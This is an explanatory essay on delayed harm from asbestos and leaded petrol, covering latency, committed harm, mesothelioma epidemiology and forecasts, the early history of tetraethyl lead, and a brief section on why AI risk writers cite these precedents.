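# Delayed harm from lead, asbestos and CFCs, and what it implies for AI

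## What delayed harm means and why these three cases are studied

Some technologies harm people or the environment only long after they come into use. By then, buildings, skills, contracts and institutions may depend on them, which makes them very costly to remove. This state is called entrenchment. The question is whether a technology can become entrenched before anyone can see the damage. Something close to this happened with asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

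Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a 2001 European Environment Agency report, lists boiler insulation, fireproofing and brake linings among its uses. People who breathed the dust developed asbestosis (a lung disease), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that normally kills within a year. From the 1920s, refiners added lead compounds to petrol to stop engines knocking. The exhaust spread lead through air, soil and dust, and it harmed children's developing brains at doses too small to make them visibly ill. CFCs are synthetic gases that react with almost nothing at ground level, which made them attractive as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners and as propellants in aerosol cans. High in the atmosphere, they break down and destroy ozone, which filters the sun's ultraviolet radiation.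 More of that radiation then reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

### Five moments and the time between them

The history of a delayed harm has five moments. To see how they relate, suppose a company starts selling a floor sealant in 1950, and its dust causes a kidney disease exactly 25 years after a person first breathes it.

| Moment | What happens | Year for the sealant |
|---|---|---|
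| Exposure begins | People or ecosystems first meet the hazard in ordinary use | 1950 |
| Early warning | Someone publishes the first credible evidence or argument that it may cause serious harm | 1978 |
| Harm accepted | Scientists and authorities generally agree that the harm is real | 1990 |
| Effective control | Measures that reduce the harm take effect, here a ban on sales | 1998 |
| Harm ends | The last person whom the hazard will injure falls ill | 2055 |

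The 25 years between first exposure and disease are the *latency period*. The biology of the disease determines its length, so no authority can shorten it. The first patients appear in 1975, and a factory doctor describes a cluster of them in 1978. Other doctors and the health ministry take twelve years to agree with her, which is the *recognition lag*, and the ban takes another eight, which is the *response lag*. The sealant stays in old floors for 32 years after the ban, which is its *persistence*, until builders, including the one who becomes ill in 2055, tear up the last of those floors in 2030.

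The longer the latency period, the more harm is already unavoidable when the warning comes. Suppose 1,000 people a year breathe the dust for the first time, and 100 of them eventually fall ill. At the start of 1978 the doctor could find at most 300 patients in the whole country, three years' worth, but 28 years of exposure would eventually make 2,800 people ill. The other 2,500 are *committed harm*, the harm that past exposure will still cause even if all new exposure stops today. When exposure is steady, committed harm equals the number of cases each year of exposure adds multiplied by the latency period, here 100 × 25. A government that banned the sealant and stripped every floor on the day of the doctor's paper would still face all 2,500 cases. The twenty years of argument and delay that followed added 2,000 more. If the latency period were five years and the lags were the same, committed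 harm at the warning would be only 500, and the twenty-year delay would account for most of the later harm.

Committed harm occurs in real cases as well as the invented one. In the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), the European Environment Agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that asbestos and CFCs had set up decades-long "pipelines" of consequences that nobody could stop.

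Dates are harder to fix in real cases than in the sealant example, and they often depend on judgement. Asbestos causes diseases with different latency periods, which Gee and Greenberg put at an average of 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. The start of effective control is also hard to date. Britain regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions up to 1968, and the government did not decide on a full ban until 1998. If the 1931 rules count as effective control, it came about a year after the official study that confirmed asbestosis, but the lag was decades if control means protecting most of the people at risk. The second reading seems better because the rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out insulation workers and other users, who faced higher exposures.

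The moments also do not have to come in order. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs on the basis of theory, before anyone had identified a loss of ozone. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the US ban on CFC propellants in aerosols to 1978 and the publication of the British Antarctic Survey's measurements of ozone loss to 1985. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in 1987, before there was evidence linking the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, according to Open University course material. Some controls therefore came before full acceptance, so a response lag measured from acceptance would be negative.

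### Harm nobody foresaw and harm that somebody knew about

A long delay may mean that nobody could have known about the harm, or that somebody knew and no action followed. These two situations call for different remedies. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, provides terms for distinguishing them.

The editors first distinguish three states of knowledge. Under *risk*, an assessor knows all the possible outcomes and can attach a probability to each. Under *uncertainty*, the assessor has no adequate basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, the assessor doesn't know some of the possible outcomes, so even a careful calculation leaves them out. Ignorance can be *societal*, meaning that nobody has the knowledge, or *institutional*, meaning that the knowledge exists but is not available to the decision-makers.

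CFCs before 1974 are the editors' leading example of societal ignorance. Chemists had tested the gases under ordinary conditions and found them less hazardous than the refrigerants they replaced. No one had asked what would happen to them in the stratosphere, so no assessment considered the possibility of an ozone hole. Another of the report's cases, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, is a clear example of institutional ignorance. Britain's agriculture ministry learned of the new disease in cattle but did not tell the Department of Health until about 17 months later. Better communication between ministries could have fixed that problem, but it could not have helped with CFCs in 1960, when no one yet knew of the danger. For societal ignorance the editors recommend research and a diversity of technologies, reasoning that a surprise does less damage when the world does not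 depend on a single product.

Some warnings reached decision-makers but changed little, so these cases don't fit either kind of ignorance. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to serve as a factory inspector in Britain, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. The Chief Inspector of Factories printed such observations in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians and officials. Gee and Greenberg write that people ignored these observations without refuting them. Jiménez Beltrán, in his preface, judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

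He writes in his preface that asbestos took everyone by surprise, yet a paragraph later he dates the first clear warning to 1898. Both can be true, because asbestos causes more than one disease. Deane's warning concerned lung damage from dust. The strong evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that could follow only a few months of exposure, appeared in 1960. So officials could neglect a known hazard of asbestos while society was still ignorant of a worse one. Gee and Greenberg argue that action against asbestosis before the cancers were discovered would at least have reduced the toll from them. This seems right, and it weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen the worst outcome, because the risk of asbestosis already justified the controls that would have limited it.

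Physicians had known that lead was poisonous long before refiners added it to petrol, but they had no way to measure the damage small doses did to children who seemed well.

Even societal ignorance is rarely complete. The European Environment Agency's editors point out that people knew from early on that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. Anyone could have deduced that a problem, if one arose, would take many years to go away. This is a limited reason for care with persistent substances, because we can infer from persistence how long a harm would last, but not whether there will be one.

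### The two *Late lessons* volumes

The European Community established the European Environment Agency in 1993 to give policymakers objective information about the environment. David Gee, who worked there, started the project that became *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including asbestos, CFCs and related gases, benzene, and the collapse of fisheries. Its subtitle gives the period as 1896 to 2000 because the first reports of injuries from radiation were made in 1896.

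Each case study in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* addresses four questions: when the first credible scientific early warning appeared; what regulators and others did or failed to do about the risk, and when; what costs and benefits followed, and who bore or received them; and what future decision-makers can learn. The agency asked contributors to judge past decisions by what people could know at the time, not with hindsight. The editors drew twelve lessons from the answers. They also found that years or decades passed between the identification of a problem and effective action in many of the cases, and more than a century in some.

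The question about costs was the hardest. Most of the contributors were technical experts, not economists, and the editors doubted that anyone could credibly reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure. The volume is therefore a better guide to when people knew about the harms and acted on them than to what earlier action would have cost.

Lead was not among the 14 cases. It was added in the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), published that January. The volume adds 20 case studies in 750 pages, according to the agency's press release, reproduced in PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. Herbert Needleman, whose studies of children were central to the dispute over lead, wrote the chapter on leaded petrol with Gee. The volume also covers hazards still under dispute, such as nanotechnology and radiation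 from mobile phones. Its authors worked from seven questions instead of four, and experts in each field reviewed the case studies.

Many of the authors had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, and Gee had visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union's health and safety adviser. Michael Gilbertson, who wrote on pollution in the Great Lakes, had spent most of his career studying it and pressing for a clean-up. The European Environment Agency pointed this out in 2001 and defended it, saying it wanted people who already knew their cases thoroughly. Their involvement casts little doubt on the dates of publications and laws, which anyone can check. It matters more for judgments, such as how strong a warning looked when it appeared or whether officials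 had a reasonable excuse for waiting. The companies and regulators concerned might disagree on those points.

The choice of cases is a further limit. The European Environment Agency picked well-known hazards whose effects scientists now understand. All 14 are what it calls false negatives, things that governments and others once regarded as harmless but that turned out not to be. The agency also looked for false alarms, in which a warning led to restrictions on something later shown to be harmless. It invited industry representatives to submit examples and discussed a published list of about 25, but found no suitable case. In the 2013 volume, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, part of an examination of some 80 candidates, concluded that real false alarms were few.

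A collection built this way can show how delay happens when a hazard is real, but it cannot by itself show how often early warnings prove correct, because false alarms had little chance of being included. The agency also had its own position, and its web page for the 2013 report presents the project as illustrating the damage done by neglecting the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before cause and effect are proven.

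### Why AI researchers cite these cases

AI researchers cite these histories because they want precedents for a technology that spreads widely before anyone has observed it for long. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite lead, asbestos and CFCs in support of slow rollouts, and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has compared machine learning to asbestos. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as a precedent for harm to people outside the chain of production and use, and compares them to the energy consumption of data centres. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses climate change, another slow environmental harm. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 but began to form a consensus only in the 1980s, and he concludes that warnings are sometimes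 not enough. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its cause. If so, AI would have no close counterpart to the long wait for the first patients, and the more relevant part of these histories would be how people responded once they had been warned.

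## Asbestos: a disease that appears decades after exposure

Asbestos disease is less regular than the illness caused by the invented floor sealant, which appeared in every patient exactly 25 years after they first breathed the dust. The yearly risk of mesothelioma keeps rising for decades after a person's last exposure to asbestos. Biology alone would have made the harm slow to appear, but it explains only part of the delay.

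### How the fibres cause disease

Industry mainly used three kinds of asbestos: chrysotile (white), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). All three split lengthwise into ever finer fibres. A visible fibre is a bundle of some two million fibrils, according to Gee and Greenberg, and measuring the fibrils accurately requires an electron microscope. The thinnest fibres travel deepest into the lung, according to *Asbestos (Chrysotile, Amosite, Crocidolite, Tremolite, Actinolite and Anthophyllite)* (2012), a review by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency.

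White blood cells called macrophages normally clear the lung by engulfing dust, but a long fibre does not fit inside one. According to EPA (2008), a draft review that the US Environmental Protection Agency prepared for outside experts, the macrophage seems to keep releasing reactive chemicals and inflammatory signals that injure nearby cells, after which other cells lay down collagen and scar tissue gradually builds up. Iron in the fibres can make the chemicals more damaging. The scarring, called asbestosis, stiffens the lung and makes the patient short of breath, and it may continue long after exposure has stopped.

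How the fibres cause cancer is less clear. Researchers have seen them enter cells and disturb the spindle, the structure that separates chromosomes when a cell divides. The reactive chemicals can also damage DNA, and the fibres may stimulate cells to multiply. EPA described these possibilities and concluded that the mechanism was still unknown. The evidence against asbestos has therefore come mainly from counting illnesses and deaths, which takes a long time when the disease develops slowly.

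The usual explanation for the long delay is that a cancer needs several separate changes in one line of cells, each a rare accident. If asbestos causes an early change, the cell and its descendants must still undergo the others, and the chance that they have done so grows steeply with time. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) supports this explanation with records of deaths from 1967 to 1979 among 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union. The death rate from the disease depended on the years since first exposure and hardly at all on age at the start. Men who started the work later in life did not die of mesothelioma sooner after starting, as they should have if it arose because ageing bodies lose their defences.

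In lung cancer, asbestos seems to act at a later stage, on cells already partway to becoming cancerous. This would explain why lung cancer has a shorter latency period, averaging 20 to 25 years compared with about 40 for mesothelioma. Smoking also contributes to lung cancer but not to mesothelioma. In research that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer fivefold and smoking alone raised it tenfold, while the two together raised it more than fiftyfold.

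Individual cases vary widely around these averages. In *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, a study of workers from an Australian mine and mill, the shortest time from first exposure to diagnosis was under 13 years and the longest was 58. The average was 35.4 years, but this average was bound to rise because former workers were still falling ill more than 40 years after the mine closed.

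### The evidence from 1898 to 1964

Tweedale (2002), in *Asbestos and its lethal legacy*, points out that the public has thought of asbestos as a hazard since the 1960s and 1970s, but by then people had known for at least 60 years that it could kill. The early evidence was real but limited. When Lucy Deane reported on asbestos work in 1898, she had cases of lung injury that doctors attributed to the job, and a government medical inspector's microscope examination, which showed sharp, glass-like particles. She wrote that convincing proof would require reliable comparative statistics of deaths, which inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile for a single factory.

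A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man had spent the first ten in the carding room, which he considered the most dangerous part of the works. He told Murray that ten people had been working there when he arrived, and that all but him had died, at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, but said that he had only the man's word for the deaths. He also said the disease was less likely to occur in future because employers were now reportedly taking considerable care to control dust.

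The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths or examined the remaining workers, although either would have taken little work. In the same year a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and the authorities largely ignored him too. British officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer loses money if it wrongly assumes that a trade is safe, which may be why insurers needed less evidence to act.

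In 1930, Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Price, a factory inspector, published the first health survey of asbestos workers. They studied 363 workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The share was 66% among those with 20 years or more in the job and zero among those with less than four. This difference was unlikely to be a coincidence, and it shows how easily a factory with mostly new staff could have appeared safe. The disease was probably more common than they found, because they examined only current workers and missed those who had left through illness.

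Lung cancer was harder to attribute to asbestos because it has other causes. Case reports appeared in the American, British and German medical literature from 1935, but a few cancers among asbestosis patients could have been chance. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. Doll compared them with deaths in the general population and found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among people with 20 years or more of exposure. His paper came out in 1955, although the company's directors had tried to suppress it. Doll could not tell whether conditions were safe after dust control improved, because too few workers had spent 20 years under them. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the latency lacuna.

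Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that a cluster of cases stands out. In the mid-1950s a South African doctor named Sleggs noticed such a cluster in an asbestos mining area and sent samples to a pathologist, Wagner. The two men toured the area, asking families and colleagues where each patient had lived and worked. They found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some patients had never worked with it but had played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published the findings in 1960.

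Many healthy people in a mining district may also have had contact with asbestos, so evidence from elsewhere mattered. In London, Newhouse searched a hospital's pathology records from 1917 to 1964 and found 76 cases of mesothelioma. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

In the United States, Irving Selikoff wanted to know whether asbestos harmed people who used asbestos products as well as those who mined asbestos or made the products. A manufacturer refused him access to its records, so he turned to the insulation workers' union. As Garfinkel recounted in 1984, Selikoff and the statistician Cuyler Hammond listed 632 men with at least 20 years' experience of the work. They then counted the deaths among them from 1943 to 1962 and compared the total with the number expected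 from the death rates of white American men. Because they started from old records, they could complete a 20-year study in a short time.

| Period | All deaths: observed | All deaths: expected | Lung and pleural cancer: observed | Lung and pleural cancer: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

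Over the 20 years, 45 men died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lungs), when 6.6 such deaths were expected. In the first five years, the group had a lower overall death rate than the general population. Anyone who looked only at total deaths in 1947 would have thought insulation work was healthy, although deaths from these cancers were already several times the expected number. There had been only six, too few to support a firm conclusion.

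Selikoff and Newhouse presented their results at a conference in New York in October 1964, and by then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Recognition took about four years for mesothelioma, compared with about 32 for asbestosis. For lung cancer, it depended on the country. The German authorities accepted the link in 1938, three years after the first case reports in the medical literature, and made the disease compensable in 1943. The British government made it compensable only some 30 years after Doll's paper, and then only for workers who also had asbestosis. The latency period was the same in both countries, so it cannot explain the difference. The rise in smoking made the link harder to prove in later decades, which explains part of Britain's delay but not why British officials were unpersuaded in 1938.

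### How the risk of mesothelioma grows with time

Epidemiologists can express the delay for mesothelioma as a formula, which EPA adopted in 1986. For the first ten years after exposure begins, the risk is zero. Once more than ten years have passed since exposure ended, the yearly death rate is

K × C × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

In this formula, t is the number of years since first exposure, d is the number of years the exposure lasted, C is the concentration of fibres in the air, and K is a constant for the potency of the fibres. Between those two times the second cubed term drops out, leaving K × C × (t − 10)³. *Exposure to Amosite-Containing Ceiling Boards in a Public School in Switzerland* (Vernez, Duperrex and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula with the same conditions.

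The cubes come from assuming that each moment of exposure has no effect for ten years and then adds a yearly risk that grows with the square of the time after those ten years. Adding up these risks over d years of exposure gives the difference between two cubes, times a constant included in K. The 1982 paper does not give this formula, and summarised the death rate as rising with the third or fourth power of time since first exposure. But Peto and colleagues also tried the square of time with a ten-year lag, which fitted the data equally well beyond 15 years and better before that.

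For a single year of exposure, d is 1, and the bracket gives these values:

| Years since first exposure | Calculation | Units of risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 |
| 20 | 10³ − 9³ | 271 |
| 30 | 20³ − 19³ | 1,141 |
| 40 | 30³ − 29³ | 2,611 |
| 50 | 40³ − 39³ | 4,681 |

Between year 20 and year 40 the yearly risk rises almost tenfold, although the person has had no further exposure. With EPA's value for K (0.00000001) and air containing 10 fibres per millilitre, the risk is about 27 deaths a year per million people at year 20 and about 260 at year 40. IARC cites estimates of 8 to 40 fibres per millilitre for jobs in a Canadian asbestos-cement factory in 1949.

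If someone has this one year of exposure at age 20 and lives to 80, less than 1% of their accumulated mesothelioma risk falls in the first 20 years and about 21% in the first 40. A study that followed such workers for 20 years would therefore miss almost all the mesotheliomas. Some people die of other causes first, which shifts the balance towards the earlier years, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

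This is also why starting young is more dangerous, even though age itself makes little difference to the death rate at a given time after first exposure. Peto and colleagues calculated that an insulation worker who started at 20 had a 15% chance of dying of mesothelioma before 80, compared with 7% for one who started at 30 and 3% for one who started at 40. Older recruits usually died of something else before the cancer could develop.

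Britain's 1969 dust limit of 2 fibres per millilitre took no account of cancer. According to the formula, a person who worked at that level from age 20 to 60 and lived to 80 would have roughly a 3% risk of mesothelioma, before allowing for other causes of death. Regulators did not have the formula in 1969, but Wagner's paper had been published nine years earlier.

Such figures are rough guides. EPA could calculate K directly from only four studies, and the highest value was about twelve times the lowest. The fibre counts in those studies also did not distinguish between types of asbestos. Most specialists think crocidolite and amosite cause mesothelioma more readily than chrysotile, but disagree about how much more. The risk may also not keep climbing. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* cites a large study in which the rate of pleural mesothelioma seemed to level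 off 40 to 45 years after first exposure. Despite these uncertainties, the long delay appears in every group of workers in the 1982 paper.

### The forecast of 1999 and the deaths since

Across a whole country, the delay is longer than the average latency period. Gee and Greenberg put the peak in Britain's asbestos imports 50 to 60 years before the predicted peak in mesothelioma deaths. Men who started work when asbestos use was heaviest were at greatest risk, and their yearly risk kept rising as they aged, so deaths were likely to peak when that generation reached its seventies.

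Peto, Decarli and colleagues based their forecast in *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (1999) on this pattern. They used deaths from pleural cancer among men in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1970 to 1989 to estimate how the death rate varied with age and year of birth, then projected each generation's deaths forward. They tested the method on deaths from 1990–94, which they had left out of the calculation. For these countries and Hungary together, it predicted 9,686 deaths among men aged 45 to 84, and the recorded number was 9,672.

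The forecast was that mesothelioma deaths among men in Western Europe would rise from about 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 around 2018, and total about 250,000 over 35 years. About one in 150 men born between 1945 and 1950 would die of the disease. For Britain, the forecast peak was about 1,750 pleural cancer deaths a year among men in 2015–19. British death certificates recorded about 1.6 mesotheliomas for every pleural cancer, so this peak corresponds to about 2,800 mesothelioma deaths a year.

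Mesothelioma killed an average of 2,091 British men a year from 2011 to 2020, fewer than forecast. This figure comes from Boys & Maughan's *HSE Publishes Asbestos-related Disease Statistics for 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary of figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The forecast for the peak was about a third too high, although the periods do not match exactly. The forecast was much more accurate about timing, as deaths stayed high through the 2010s and then declined.

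The forecasters had assumed that men born around 1950 would suffer the same death rates as men born around 1945. *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, a later analysis with data to 2001, found that the worst-affected men had been born around 1940. The 1999 paper had given a similar warning because early figures for 1995 and 1996 suggested fewer deaths than predicted among men born since 1935. The heaviest exposures had also ended earlier in some trades than in others, and exposure in construction continued after 1970. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) suggests that men's deaths may have declined earlier than women's because industries such as shipbuilding, which mainly employed men, eliminated heavy exposures first.

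Researchers elsewhere in Europe also risked expecting the decline too soon. Pelucchi, Malvezzi and colleagues (2004), in *The Mesothelioma epidemic in Western Europe*, saw only a modest rise in men's pleural cancer deaths in France, Germany and Italy in the late 1990s and suggested that the epidemic might be levelling off. *Predictions of Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma in Italy* reports that deaths in Italy instead rose in every five-year period up to 2010–14, and puts the peak in 2020–24, about 30 years after the country banned asbestos in 1992.

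Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024, 109 fewer than the year before, according to Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*, a law firm's summary of the official figures. The annual average for 2011–20 was 2,508. The 2024 figure is provisional and may rise a little because some deaths are registered late. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) added 37 late-registered deaths to the 2023 total. The fall has been almost entirely among men. About 417 women a year died in 2011–20, and 416 in the first count for 2023, calculated by subtracting men's deaths from the totals.

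Mesothelioma accounts for less than half of asbestos-related deaths. UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), a trade association's digest of the official statistics, gives about 5,000 deaths a year from all asbestos-related diseases. Asbestos is estimated to cause about as many deaths from lung cancer as from mesothelioma, and another 503 death certificates in 2024 mentioned asbestosis but not mesothelioma. The lung cancer figure is an estimate because doctors usually cannot tell which of a smoker's exposures caused the tumour.

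Britain's full ban took effect in 1999, 25 years before these deaths. Because the risk of mesothelioma is zero for the first ten years after exposure begins and low for the next ten, almost all the mesothelioma deaths in 2024 must be committed harm from exposure before the ban. HSE expects the number of deaths to keep falling over the next decade.

### Where asbestos is still in use

France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, then a major producer, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. A panel there ruled for France in 2000, and the appeal body did the same in 2001, finding that a government may act on a respected minority scientific opinion and need not quantify the risk. An EU-wide ban took effect in January 2005. Canada banned asbestos in 2018, with some exemptions.

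The United States acted later still, in March 2024, when the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies were still known to import. The rule gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to replace chrysotile. In June 2025 the agency told a federal court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan in July.

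Many other countries kept using asbestos after the European bans. World production fell from a peak of about 5.1 million tonnes in 1975 to 2.2 million in 2007, according to IARC, but consumption rose in China, India, Kazakhstan and Ukraine between 2000 and 2003. Many of the mesotheliomas among people who first breathed the fibres in those years will not appear until the 2040s.

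## Lead: a known poison whose low-level damage went unmeasured

Physicians knew lead was a poison about eighteen centuries before refiners added it to petrol. Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, wrote that lead "makes the mind give way", a line Needleman and Gee quote in the title of *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1786 Benjamin Franklin complained that people could know about the harm from lead for a long time before they acted on it. By 1892 an Australian doctor had traced lead poisoning in ten children to the paint on verandas and window frames.

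All these patients were visibly ill from large doses, and for decades hardly anyone studied the effects of small ones. The delay therefore had a different cause than in the asbestos case. Lead harms a child's brain within a few years, but neither a parent nor a family doctor can see the damage.

### How lead came into petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines, which compress the fuel harder before burning it. Ordinary petrol ignited too early in these engines, causing a violent rattle called knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the company's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. Lead was not technically the best of the team's candidates, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), but a penny's worth treated a gallon. Alcohol also prevented knock, and Midgley had promoted a blend containing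 30% alcohol in 1921. Yet in 1925 he told chemists that lead was the only material available.

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there wanted experiments, but according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the relevant division objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the companies instead. Midgley replied that they had considered the question very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

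The first victims were workers who made the additive and breathed its concentrated vapour. At Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, five of 49 workers died within five days in October 1924, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Rosner and Markowitz add two earlier deaths at Dayton and four at a DuPont plant, which workers called the House of the Butterflies because so many of them hallucinated insects. Kovarik, however, counts as many as 19 deaths at the three sites. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded petrol.

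The deaths made the additive notorious, but its makers replied that motorists encountered it only in a very dilute form. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that seemed to support this claim. General Motors had paid for the work, and the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, had a contractual right to approve the results before publication. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up the way it would in a street.

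### The conference of 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought together more than 100 people from industry and public health in Washington for a meeting that lasted less than seven hours. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, opened the industry's case by saying there was no evidence of danger to the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation.

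Hayhurst's argument would have been sound for a poison that quickly caused an unmistakable illness, but Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, testified that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would not recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) reports that Henderson had predicted in a speech a month earlier that the poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He was right about the delay, but he was thinking of mild cases that doctors would miss, and did not foresee that lead would lower the intelligence of children with no symptoms.

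The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. No blood test for lead existed yet. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, examiners found stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells, in many of the men but did not understand it as a warning. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided regulations controlled the product's distribution and use.

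Its members knew how little they had shown. They wrote that longer exposure might turn even slight storage of lead in the body into chronic disease, and they urged the government to pay for long-term studies, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next 40 years, Needleman and Gee write, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. In 1959 the Public Health Service convened a committee to consider allowing a third more of it in each gallon. The committee's members prepared by reading, among other papers, the reports of 1925 and 1926.

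### Kehoe, Patterson and the missing baseline

The companies gave Kehoe a laboratory in Cincinnati, and he dominated lead research until the 1960s. He held that everyone absorbs some lead from nature and that the body excretes about as much as it takes in. He thought lead did no harm below a threshold and that anyone who disagreed had to prove him wrong.

Kehoe's early evidence came from the Dayton plant, where he found lead in the excreta of both men who handled the additive and men who did not. He concluded that some lead was normal and so could not be very harmful. Critics replied that fumes could reach everyone in the plant. Kehoe came to accept this and looked in a farming village outside Mexico City for people with no exposure. The villagers also had lead in their food, utensils and excreta, and he took this as proof that the lead was natural.

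The threshold was reasonable for the illnesses doctors knew, since colic and paralysis follow large doses. Kehoe wrongly inferred that a lead level found everywhere must be natural and therefore harmless.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, exposed the mistake through his work on the age of the Earth. He had dated it to about 4.5 billion years by measuring lead isotopes in minerals, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. Mielke notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure quantities of lead small enough to study its effects at low doses. Patterson had a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, and he developed a clean room to keep out stray lead. He then measured lead in tuna from the deep Pacific, mummies buried before the Iron Age and dated layers of Greenland ice.

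In 1965 Patterson reported that people's exposure to lead was about 100 times the natural level. Needleman and Gee put the lead in modern bodies at some 600 times the pre-industrial level. Patterson proposed calling the levels of his day "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels before human pollution. By that standard the Mexican farmers were contaminated too. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publication because he wanted to see it demolished. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

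Patterson suspected that typical lead levels injured people, but he had not shown it. Showing it was difficult because there was no unexposed group for comparison, so a study could only compare people who had more lead in their bodies with people who had less. Suppose lead lowers every child's IQ in a country by at least six points, and by eight points in the worst affected children. The best possible study in that country would find a difference of two points. Average scores would not reveal the shared loss either, because test-makers set the average IQ at 100 by testing a sample of the current population.

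Officials sometimes based standards on typical lead levels. In 1982 the British government set the threshold for action at 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). It chose this number from a survey in which the vast majority of people were below it, although there was already evidence that lower levels did harm.

### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, looked for harm in children who had never seemed poisoned. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it for years. He and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, measured the lead in the teeth and asked teachers to rate the children's behaviour. They then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead and 100 with low lead.

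The results appeared in 1979. The high-lead group had an average IQ of about 102, compared with about 107 in the low-lead group. In the larger sample, teachers rated children's attention and behaviour without knowing which children had high lead levels, and poor ratings became steadily more common as tooth lead rose.
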